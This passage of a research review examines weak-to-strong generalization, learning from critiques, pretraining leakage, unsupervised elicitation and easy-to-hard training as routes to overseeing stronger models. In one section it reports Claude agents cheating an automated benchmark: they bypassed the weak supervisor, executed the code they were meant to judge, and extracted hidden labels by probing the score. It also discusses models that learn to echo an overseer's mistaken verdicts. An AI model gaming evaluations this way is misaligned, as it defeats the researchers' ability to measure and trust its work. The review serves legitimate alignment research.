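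*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a mechanism that is probably closest to what Burns and colleagues hoped for. The strong model learns the easy features of the task from its supervisor and supplies the hard ones from its pretraining. This explanation depends on the knowledge premise, because the strong model can supply only what it learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues did get weak-to-strong generalization in an image experiment where AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a strong model that had never seen a label in pretraining.

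### Weak models that write critiques

A supervisor that can't label an answer correctly may still point out that the answer leaves out a condition. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests whether such comments are enough for a strong model to improve its answers.

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, satisfied 61.6% of the requests in one attempt on IFEval, a test of instruction following. With critiques from a version about a quarter of its size, it satisfied 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

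Part of the gain on IFEval may come from the chance to revise, regardless of the critique's content. The researchers also tried harmful critiques, chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. A request counted as satisfied if any of the strong model's 16 attempts succeeded. The model scored 77.8% without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary ones and 88.0% with harmful ones. On the science questions, by contrast, the harmful critiques removed the whole benefit. The researchers did not test the strong model revising its answer without a critique, which would have separated the effect of revising from the effect of the critique.

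The researchers then trained strong models on the critiques so that they would give the improved answers without a critic. The average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On a set of 121 science questions, a smaller strong model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in its best round of training, but choosing that round requires an answer key, and by the last round the score had fallen to 39.3%.

The training also relied on an answer key. The researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. A weak critic that writes many comments, some of them useful, is a plausible overseer, but someone overseeing a superhuman model would have to pick out the useful comments without an answer key.

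### AI agents set to raise the score

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so it is a natural target for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

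The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the strong model four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

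One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based on the weak supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agreed with the label before being trained on these labels. It combines the two models' predictions into corrected labels, trains the strong model on them, and repeats the process with the trained model's predictions. Like the confidence loss, this method lets the strong model's predictions override the supervisor's labels, but it does so more carefully.

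The agents also cheated. On a maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, ignoring the weak supervisor. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but none of them had predicted the tricks.

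Even without cheating, the 0.97 is hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. One agent trained many versions that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. A score reached this way partly reflects luck with one set of questions.

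The researchers therefore tried the two leading methods on tasks the agents had not optimised for, changing only the methods' settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline for code. The second scored 0.75 on maths and made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the method as the most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The large model's initial opinions about which reply was better were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those opinions badly, because they had the model answer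 with a single letter and no reasoning. They made only one attempt, so the result is weak evidence that the methods can't work at scale.

Still, the results got worse as the test moved away from the data the agents had worked on. The agents could search much faster than people, so they could exploit more of the quirks of one dataset. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets to work on and then testing their ideas on new ones. That would make PGR a better guide to how well the ideas work on new tasks, though only on tasks that someone can check.

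## Whether weak models err as humans do

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the wrong labels came from a small language model, whereas they would come from people if people supervised a superhuman model. The errors premise is that this difference matters little. Many theorists reject it because they expect a very capable model to predict human mistakes much better than today's large models predict those of small ones.

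### The argument that a model will learn the human verdict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, claims in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, that people who rate a model's answers make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Training on their ratings rewards the model for matching them, right or wrong, so the model that matches them best will have learned the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue that tries to work out what the item means, quotes it.

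Suppose inspectors label photographs of 1,000 bridges as safe or unsafe. They get 900 right. The other 100 are corroded bridges that they label safe because fresh paint covers the rust. A model that always gave the true answer would match 900 labels, and a model that always predicted the inspectors' verdict would match all 1,000, so training would favour predicting the verdict. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because no rule could predict them.

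Yudkowsky treats this as a property of the ratings, not of the learning method, so a larger model or a better algorithm would fit the ratings more closely, mistakes included. He also claims that an AI that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the raters, but that claim depends on a further problem, which is training that searches for the overseer's errors.

Paul Christiano and colleagues' 2022 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which is about how to get a model to reveal what it knows even under worst-case assumptions, describes the same failure. It uses the term "human simulator" for a model that says what a person would say instead of giving its own best judgement. In the bridge example, a human simulator and an honest model would give the same answers on 900 bridges, so an inspector who checked those would find nothing wrong with either. They would differ only on the painted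 bridges, where the simulator's answers would match the labels better.

Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in 2015, using systems that label videos. One kind predicts which label a person would choose, and the other connects videos with descriptions directly, roughly as a person's brain does. The difference would show up on a video showing only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labelled it an apple. The first kind might answer "apple", because a person might take the bribe. Christiano thought that a search for the shortest program would tend to find the first kind, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the second. If so, what a model learns depends on which kinds of solution training tends to find, as well as on the labels.

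A real training run may also never reach the best fit, since it uses a limited number of labels and stops after a short time. Researchers can measure whether large models copy their supervisors' mistakes under these conditions.

### How much the large models copied

Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the strong model gives the same answer as its weak supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right. A strong model that got everything right would agree with it on exactly those 70. If the two agree on 80, they must share at least 10 mistakes. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

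Two models can get the same hard question wrong independently, so high agreement does not prove that the strong model copied the weak one. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy on human preferences often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. It had not seen any example twice, so it could not have memorised individual examples and must have been learning a pattern in the mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 points over training to the end. With the confidence loss, which lets the strong model disagree with the weak model's labels, stopping at the best moment gained only about five points over stopping at a point chosen using those labels. This suggests that the loss had already prevented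 much of the copying.

Burns and colleagues would expect plain fine-tuning to produce perfect imitation if data were unlimited. EleutherAI points out that, oddly, weak-to-strong generalization depends on the strong model not being too good at predicting the weak labels it is trained to predict. A model that predicted them perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

Yet larger models agreed with their supervisor less, especially on the questions it got wrong. This happened even though Burns and colleagues trained them to imitate the supervisor, did not stop the training early, and gave them more than enough capacity to do so. Earlier studies in which one model learned from another's predictions had similarly found that the learner had difficulty matching those predictions even when it was big enough to match them.

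Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this result, though it looks encouraging for weak supervision. They are concerned about imitation saliency, which is how easily the strong model can represent, and so copy, its overseer's judgements. A large language model has had extensive training in predicting what people write, but almost none in predicting what a particular small model will answer. If small models' mistakes are unusually hard for it to learn, the experiments understate how much of a problem copying will be with human overseers.

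### What happened when copying was easy

Burns and colleagues tested this worry by making the supervisor's mistakes easier to predict. In one experiment, they ran science questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its internal activations as a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list, from 10 to 1,000 numbers, and its accuracy ranged from about 58% to about 85%. The student was the same kind of classifier but had access to the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers.

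The student hardly improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. It did not always agree, because it trained on a limited number of examples with a mild penalty on complicated solutions.

The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. In a third version, they added random mistakes to the labels of the 300-number supervisor. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added mistakes.

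The result suggests that if human mistakes are easy to predict, plain training on human labels might produce a model that answers as people would if they were never tired or careless. Its answers may be more useful than the raw labels, but they would still contain every mistake that careful people share.

The accuracy of the labels doesn't by itself determine how well a strong model learns from them. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also made several sets of labels with the same error rate but with the errors in different places: on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those the strong ceiling model was least sure about, on those it got right with the most confidence, or at random. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely across these sets. The strong model learned the pattern of errors on the longest questions much faster than it learned a small model's natural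 mistakes. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

The most extreme test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* added the weak supervisor's answer after each question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The word "correct" or "incorrect" came from the weak label, so the strong model could copy its supervisor just by reading the sentence. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the loss still gave a worthwhile gain on several tasks.

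The setup is artificial, since no human overseer's verdict on a new case will be printed beside it. But a model that could predict the verdict almost perfectly would be in nearly the same position. The experiment therefore shows how bad the outcome could be if human mistakes are easy enough to predict, but not how easy they are to predict.

It also gives a reason to doubt the ranking of methods from the main experiments. Burns and colleagues tried several standard ways of discouraging a model from fitting its labels too closely, such as penalising large changes to its weights, and found no significant improvement. They note that such methods could matter more where the strong model can fit the weak labels well. A method that didn't help with small models' mistakes might therefore help with human ones. The confidence loss, which did well on the language tasks, lost most of its benefit when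 the weak labels were easy to copy.

### A dispute over the same results

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue from 2024, prompted an argument in its comments about what such experiments imply for Yudkowsky's item 20. In the dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir claims that people who press a thumbs-up button on good-looking answers will make mistakes, and that training on their choices favours a model that works out what makes them press it. The optimist Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy, but points to a result with handwritten digits, where a network can train on twenty noisy labels for every correct one and still do well, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings would cause a catastrophe instead of a similarly small loss of performance. She allows that both results might hold, for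 different kinds of system.

The result about digits has a simple explanation. Suppose the twenty noisy labels for a picture of a 1 are spread evenly over the ten digits. With the one correct label added, "1" appears three times and every other digit appears twice. Only one label in seven is right, but a network that learns these proportions and gives the most common label will be right every time.

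Suppose raters sometimes label a 1 as a 7, and a network learns to give each digit its most common label. If the raters make this mistake 20% of the time, the network still answers correctly. At 50% the two labels tie. At 60% the network calls every 1 a 7, even though 40% of the labels for 1s were right. Training on many labels can therefore correct this kind of mistake only when raters make it less than half the time.

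A commenter who defended item 20 argued that Yudkowsky had in mind a case that a study of biased label noise did not test, where the label people usually give is not the one a well-informed person would want. The researchers had kept the correct label at least as common as any other. Accuracy was near 90% when the correct label was slightly more common than a wrong one and dropped to about 50% when the two were equally common.

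An opponent replied that a mistake people make often, but less than half the time, is also regular and easy to describe. If item 20 were right, such mistakes should do more harm as they become more common, but the opponent thought the experiment showed otherwise. And if the network simply learned the most common label, as the defender claimed, its accuracy should have stayed flat until the tie, but it began to fall earlier. One suggested reason was that the noise left the network too little good data to learn from.

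The experiment with digits cannot settle whether weak models err as humans do, and the defender of item 20 thought it had little relevance either way. The more important question is whether people's most common verdict is sometimes wrong, and the sandwiching studies provide evidence that it is. In the 2022 experiment, participants were sometimes wrong even when they pooled their votes and were almost certain of the answer. Averaging the answers of more people with the same misconception would not correct it.

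The commenters also disagreed about the OpenAI experiment. The defender of item 20 read approximate figures off the graphs for one setting of the language tasks, in which the weak supervisor was right about 60% of the time. For 100 questions, the estimate works out like this:

- On the 60 questions that the supervisor got right, the strong model agreed with it about 90% of the time. It therefore got 54 of them right and 6 wrong.
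- On the 40 questions that the supervisor got wrong, the strong model agreed with it about 70% of the time. These are yes/no questions, so agreeing with a wrong answer means being wrong. The strong model got 28 wrong and 12 right.

The strong model made 34 mistakes, 28 of which the supervisor also made. The commenter attributed those 28 to copying and the other 6 to the strong model's own limits, and concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance.

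Another commenter objected that this assumes the strong model would have answered all 40 of those questions correctly if it had not copied the supervisor. Some questions are hard for both models, and models with similar training tend to have similar weaknesses. If the two models were the same size, training the strong one on correct labels would produce a model much like the supervisor, with most of the same mistakes even though it had copied none of them.

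To find out how much weak supervision cost, we need the strong ceiling, the score of the same model after training on correct labels. The graph of agreement doesn't show it. The following table keeps the commenter's figures, 60% for the supervisor and 66% for the strong model, and tries three ceilings:

| Strong ceiling | Mistakes even with correct labels | Extra mistakes with weak labels | Extra mistakes as a share of the 34 | PGR |
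|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 24 | 71% | 20% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 41% | 30% |
| 70% | 30 | 4 | 12% | 60% |

Burns and colleagues report a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model. With the commenter's figures, that would put the ceiling at 84%. The strong model would then have made 16 mistakes if trained on correct labels, so the weak labels would account for 18 of the 34, or about half. This figure is rough because it combines a median over many tasks with numbers read off a graph by eye. Still, it suggests that the estimate of 28 was too high, but that weak supervision accounted for a large share of the mistakes.

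The optimists also pointed out that larger models agreed with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, whereas one might expect the opposite if copying got worse with capability. But the objection to the estimate of 28 applies here too. A larger model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it will share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes even if its tendency to copy hasn't changed. Researchers could estimate copying better by training one version of the large model on weak labels and another on correct labels, then comparing how often each repeats the supervisor's mistakes. They could also track how the difference changes with model size.

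A further comment said that whether a model copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on whether it learns them before it learns the task. If it learns the task first, researchers can stop training before it picks up the mistakes. They could decide when to stop by studying smaller models and similar tasks for which they have good labels. The commenter thought that, with care, this would usually keep performance from getting worse as models grow, provided the model was not trying to perform badly. But performance would probably level off, because researchers would have to stop training so early. It could still fall if increasing a model's size speeds up learning the mistakes more than learning the task.

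Those who side with Yudkowsky also question whether a small loss of performance is acceptable. Simplicia argues that biased ratings would make a model slightly worse. A 90% success rate is good for reading digits, but it may be far too low for a system that could do irreversible damage with one bad decision. This objection doesn't depend on who is right about copying, but if it is right, the remaining mistakes matter more.

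### How human mistakes differ from a small model's

The errors premise would be safer if small models and people erred in the same places and for the same reasons. Some differences make the laboratory results look too good, and others make them look too bad.

There is evidence that weak models and humans differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that their weak supervisors were usually well calibrated, so answers given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time, whereas participants in the sandwiching studies were overconfident. Some methods use supervisors' confidence to decide which labels to distrust. The method from Anthropic's AI agents, for example, estimated each label's chance of being wrong partly from the weak supervisor's confidence. With human labels, such a method could accept the very mistakes it needs to find, so its laboratory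 scores probably overstate how well it would work with human supervisors.

Confidence mattered less in the simplest experiments. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the labels that the supervisor was most sure of, which helped when the labels were around 60% accurate but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. Plain fine-tuning does train the strong model on the supervisor's probabilities, however, and those would be less informative if they came from overconfident people.

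People and models also find different questions hard. Burns and colleagues note that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and the reverse. They also had GPT-4 repeatedly judge which of two questions was easier, and turned the results into difficulty ratings. They compared these ratings with the confidence of weak models and, where a dataset included them, with human difficulty ratings. The measures matched better on reasoning tasks such as maths than on some language tasks, where they did not match much. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may have made them easier for small models.

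A small model's wrong labels probably fall on different questions from a person's, and it is unclear which way this biases the experiments. A strong model might find it harder to learn from people whose mistakes cluster on the most difficult and important cases, but it might benefit from their reliable labels on easy ones. Tests with different error patterns show that the result can change greatly when the same number of mistakes falls on different questions, but they don't show which pattern human mistakes resemble.

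Other differences make the experiments look too pessimistic. The weakest supervisors were barely better than guessing on yes/no questions. Human overseers would do much better on many of the questions that matter, such as whether an assistant followed a simple instruction. The small and large models in the OpenAI study also shared a general design and a pretraining dataset, so they may have tended to make the same mistakes. A superhuman model would presumably share fewer of its human overseers' mistakes and more often have the right answer when they were wrong, so there would be more to gain from weak supervision. Training might still fail to bring out the right answer, because a model can encode the truth about the painted bridge and still have learned to report the inspector's verdict.

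In the reward modelling experiments, the "correct" labels are people's preferences between replies, so a perfect human simulator would get a perfect score. The experiments can show whether a strong model learns human preferences from a small model's imperfect labels, but not whether it would learn to choose the better reply when people mistakenly prefer the worse one, because that choice would count as an error.

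Using real human labels would more directly test whether weak models err as humans do. Burns and colleagues suggest having people at the level of third graders, who are about eight or nine, supervise the strongest available models, then checking whether the results resemble those with small models. To isolate the effect of human mistakes, researchers would need to compare these people with a small model of the same accuracy. If the strong model copied the people's mistakes much more often, that would be good evidence for imitation saliency.

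If a large language model trained on children's answers didn't copy their mistakes, theorists could still reasonably object that the result might not carry over to superhuman oversight. Adults have noticed children's mistakes and written about them, so the model could have learned both the correct answer and the common mistake from the same textbook. Nobody would have written corrections for the mistakes that all experts share when they judge superhuman work.

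## Whether the strong model had already seen the answers

A separate doubt about weak-to-strong experiments is that the strong model's pretraining data may already contain the right answers, for example in textbooks that correct common mistakes. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included science questions like those in the tests, so the weak labels may have done little more than bring out a skill that people had already demonstrated in that data. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage and warn that it could make their results too optimistic.

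Superhuman knowledge would have to come from elsewhere. It could come from reinforcement learning, as when AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, or from self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled data and may find patterns that no person has described. Such knowledge can be hard to elicit. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero can judge a position but never learned to connect its judgements with words, so no question in English would elicit them. A language model that gained new abilities through reinforcement learning would be easier to question, but it might not connect all of those abilities with the words its overseers use.

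GPT-4 needed few examples to do well on the laboratory tasks. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five examples with correct answers in the prompt. For the largest models, this was often about as good as fine-tuning on a full set of correct labels. When the weak supervisor supplied the five answers, the largest models did at least as well as they did after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the model gives text like it a high probability. If so, laboratory results overstate how well prompting would work by more than they do for fine-tuning.

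### Supervising a model that had never seen a label

To test whether the effect depends on leakage, Burns and colleagues switched from text to images. The task was to sort photographs from ImageNet into a thousand categories. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The two strong models had learned from photographs through DINO, a method that uses no captions or categories. It trains a network to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture.

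AlexNet labelled 40,000 images. The researchers used these labels to train a simple classifier on top of each DINO network, without changing the network itself, and tested it on another 10,000 images. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the performance gap recovered (PGR) in the last row:

| | Smaller strong model | Larger strong model |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 56.6 | 56.6 |
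| Strong model with AlexNet's labels | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7 | 74.9 |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The larger model gained more (7.6 points versus 4.1) but recovered a smaller share of the gap because its ceiling was much higher. The smaller model's PGR is also less reliable, because its ceiling is only 7.1 points above AlexNet's score.

Neither strong model was pretrained on category labels, and neither could be prompted. The result therefore rules out the most pessimistic interpretation of the language experiments, that weak supervision works only by making a model recall demonstrations from its pretraining data.

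The knowledge was still of an easy kind. Photographs of zebras look alike, so a DINO network probably represents them similarly before it gets any labels, and AlexNet's labels then only have to name an existing group. People invented the categories and supplied the correct answers, so a model could not have scored higher by knowing something they didn't. An overseer of a superhuman model might want knowledge that doesn't fall into such neat groups, or that people have no concept for.

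The design may also have made AlexNet's mistakes hard to copy. The researchers trained only the final classifier, using features that were learned without AlexNet. A strong model that can't reproduce its supervisor's errors tends to outperform the supervisor, so some of the gain may have come from this restriction. Burns and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and ask for more systematic work on leakage.

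### Training without an overseer

If the right answers are already in the model, it may not need weak labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels a set of examples itself and an algorithm searches for the labels that fit together best. The researchers then use those labels to fine-tune or prompt the model.

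The score for a set of labels has two parts. Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can guess each label when it sees all the others. The second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that both carry the label "correct". Together they give:

score = α × (sum of the logarithms of the guessed probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

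Here α sets the weight given to predictability. The check for contradictions prevents the trivial solution of giving every example the same label. On one of the tasks, the search almost always ended in that solution when the researchers removed the check.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and gradually improves the set. It picks an example, has the model label it given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck early, it also keeps some that lower the score, but fewer as the search goes on.

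With Llama 3 models, ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% on maths solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% on questions about common misconceptions. At predicting which of two replies people would prefer, it scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for training on crowd workers' labels.

If a model can get that close to its ceiling with no overseer, a high PGR in a weak-to-strong experiment on a similar task is weak evidence that the overseer's labels contributed much.

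Wen and colleagues considered whether Llama had memorised the tests. They point out that its accuracy before the procedure was 60% on the misconceptions and no better than chance on the other two tasks, which makes memorised answers less likely. But even without memorised answers, leakage can come from pretraining text in which many people solve maths problems and correct misconceptions.

The ICM paper's test of superhuman ability is better evidence for the knowledge premise. The model saw two blog posts and had to pick the one written by a man. Five hired readers were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while a model prompted with the readers' labels did worse. People rarely explain in writing how to do this, and these readers could barely do it, so the model had probably learned the skill from patterns across a lot of text. But an author's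 gender is a simple fact that any overseer understands, and bloggers often mention theirs, so the model could learn the link between style and gender from its training text.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The method labelled 5,000 pairs of replies for a reward model, which guided the assistant's training. On another reward model, the assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code.

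The reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was slightly more accurate than the one trained on human labels. So on present tasks, good human labels still helped the stronger model. Wen and colleagues expect this to change once models are broadly superhuman.

ICM did no better than chance on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM failed because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model's understanding of the task.

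### Truth and what a person would say

ICM can also fail when another concept is more salient than the truth. Take four bridges and an inspector who, like those in the earlier example, calls a rusty bridge safe if fresh paint hides the rust:

| Bridge | True condition | Inspector's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No rust | Safe | Safe |
| Rust in plain view | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Rust under paint, first bridge | Unsafe | Safe |
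| Rust under paint, second bridge | Unsafe | Safe |

Neither column contradicts itself, since neither calls the same bridge both safe and unsafe. Suppose a model gives each entry in the "true condition" column a probability of 0.9 when shown the other three, and each entry in the inspector's column a probability of 0.95, perhaps because its training data included thousands of inspection reports. With α at 50, Wen and colleagues' starting value, the true column scores 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or −21.1, and the inspector's column scores −10.3. ICM would choose the inspector's verdicts, because the score favors whichever pattern the model can predict more easily. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would choose the truth.

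Stricter consistency checks would not help if the inspector's opinions are coherent. An inspector who thinks a bridge is safe for lorries will also think it is safe for bicycles. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues hope that properties such as consistency could pick out the right answers without a checker. But a good human simulator, a model that says what a person would say, would be consistent too.

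Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result about an earlier method, contrast-consistent search. That method searches a model's internal activations for a classifier that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that are close to zero or one and add up to one. A classifier can meet these criteria perfectly by detecting any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The method also can't distinguish the truth from its opposite, so researchers use correct answers to decide which end of the scale means "true".

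The proof shows that misleading classifiers exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to film reviews and tried several unsupervised methods for judging whether each review was positive. In one test, they put "Banana" or "Shed" at random at the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and the methods often detected the added word instead. In another, the text described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a random opinion as hers. The methods detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the classifiers may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, so the experiment does not prove that the classifiers had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

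Collin Burns, the first author of the OpenAI study, argued in 2022 that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text on the internet, and that each set of beliefs could pass a consistency check.

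Burns also suggested a way to choose between the features. On questions too hard for people, the feature for "what a human would say" should be close to 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident. This would work where people know they don't know the answer. It fails in the painted bridges example, where the inspector is confident and wrong, as participants in the sandwiching studies often were.

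### When something else is more prominent than the truth

Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability partly in response to Farquhar and colleagues. Whether it helps depends on how often the truth is the easiest pattern to find, and ordinary benchmarks may make the truth unusually easy to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which another pattern competed strongly with the truth. One dataset paired a right and a wrong maths solution and added an extra feature to one of them at random. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

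Another dataset contained political claims from a fact-checking website, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the task was to identify accurate claims, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. In a third dataset, the task was to find sexually explicit comments, but most methods' answers tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

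Canavan and colleagues used a method that needs less compute instead of ICM. The model labels examples over several rounds, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. It failed on the political claims but was the only method that did not fail on the comments. The tests also used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods. They are good evidence that consistency methods can follow the wrong pattern, but weaker evidence about how often ICM would do so in a frontier model.

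Canavan and colleagues ran a further test relevant to Burns's suggestion about confidence. They mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but all of the unsupervised methods were about equally confident in both. Averaging many classifiers, or adding correct labels from an easier task, helped in some of the experiments, but neither reliably solved any of the problems.

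*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that ICM, debate and repeated self-labelling all have the same goal: to make a model's answers as likely as possible when taken together. It proves that this improves the model if the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the correct data. Removing the overseer therefore removes the overseer's mistakes, but makes the result depend even more on the premise that the model already has the relevant knowledge.

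Canavan and colleagues had correct labels for scoring, so they could see that their methods had failed. They give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch an AI that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. No one would have correct labels for that task, so the method could keep reporting the wrong pattern undetected until it caused serious harm.

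## Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

People judge some cases much more reliably than others. A programmer could never check a million lines of code, but can say with near certainty whether ten lines do what the user asked. Overseers could therefore label only the cases they are sure to get right, and rely on the model to extend the rule to the rest. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. It tests the tasks premise more directly than any other design, because the training cases deliberately differ from the test cases.

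In weak-to-strong supervision, some of the training labels are wrong and the test cases resemble the training cases. In an easy-to-hard experiment, every training label is right, but the test cases are harder than the training cases. The errors premise therefore matters less, because the model has no mistakes to copy, and the tasks premise matters more. Burns and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment and thought it unclear which was closer to the real problem.

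### Chess puzzles and language tasks

The website Lichess gives each of its chess puzzles an Elo rating, which goes up when people fail to solve the puzzle and down when they succeed. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct first moves of puzzles rated below a cutoff, trying cutoffs from 800 to 1300. They tested the models on puzzles of all ratings and, separately, on those rated 2000 or more.

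On the full set of puzzles, models fine-tuned only on those rated 800 or below did well and beat the same pretrained models without fine-tuning. On the hard puzzles, they did about the same as those models or slightly worse. The benefit often extended beyond the training range to ratings of 1500 or higher before disappearing, so an overseer who could check puzzles only up to 1500 would have seen only improvement.

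The ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty for the models, because they measure how hard it is for people to find the whole sequence of moves, whereas the models had to find only the first.

The language tasks had no difficulty ratings, so the researchers rated each question by the smallest model that, along with every larger model, answered it correctly. If only the second of four models of increasing size gets a question wrong, for example, the question has the difficulty of the third model. The researchers trained models on questions up to a given difficulty, always with correct labels and the same number of examples, and tested them on questions of all difficulties.

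Even when every label was right, accuracy generally rose as the researchers allowed harder questions into the training set. Large models still often did well after training only on easy questions. In a preliminary test that used GPT-4's difficulty ratings instead, training on the easiest 30% of questions worked very well. But those ratings may have been noisy, in which case the "easy" questions included some hard ones.

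### Optimistic results from 2023 and 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much is lost by training on easy questions instead of hard ones. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems. They sorted questions by six human measures of difficulty, such as grade level and the number of reasoning steps, and by one measure based on models. Their main score, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), applies to accuracy on the hard test questions:

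SGR = (model trained on easy questions − untrained model) ÷ (model trained on hard questions − untrained model)

"Untrained" here means pretrained but given no examples of the task. If that model scores 50%, and training raises its score to 58% with easy questions and 60% with hard ones, SGR is 80%.

With Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and eight or ten worked examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% on the human measures. On college questions, it stayed near 100% for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters when the examples were high-school questions. It was lower with much easier examples, at 74% with eighth-grade questions (for pupils aged about 13) and 57% with third-grade questions.

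Hase and colleagues also tested cases where hard questions have less reliable labels. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on the hard test than training on the hard ones. They concluded that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought.

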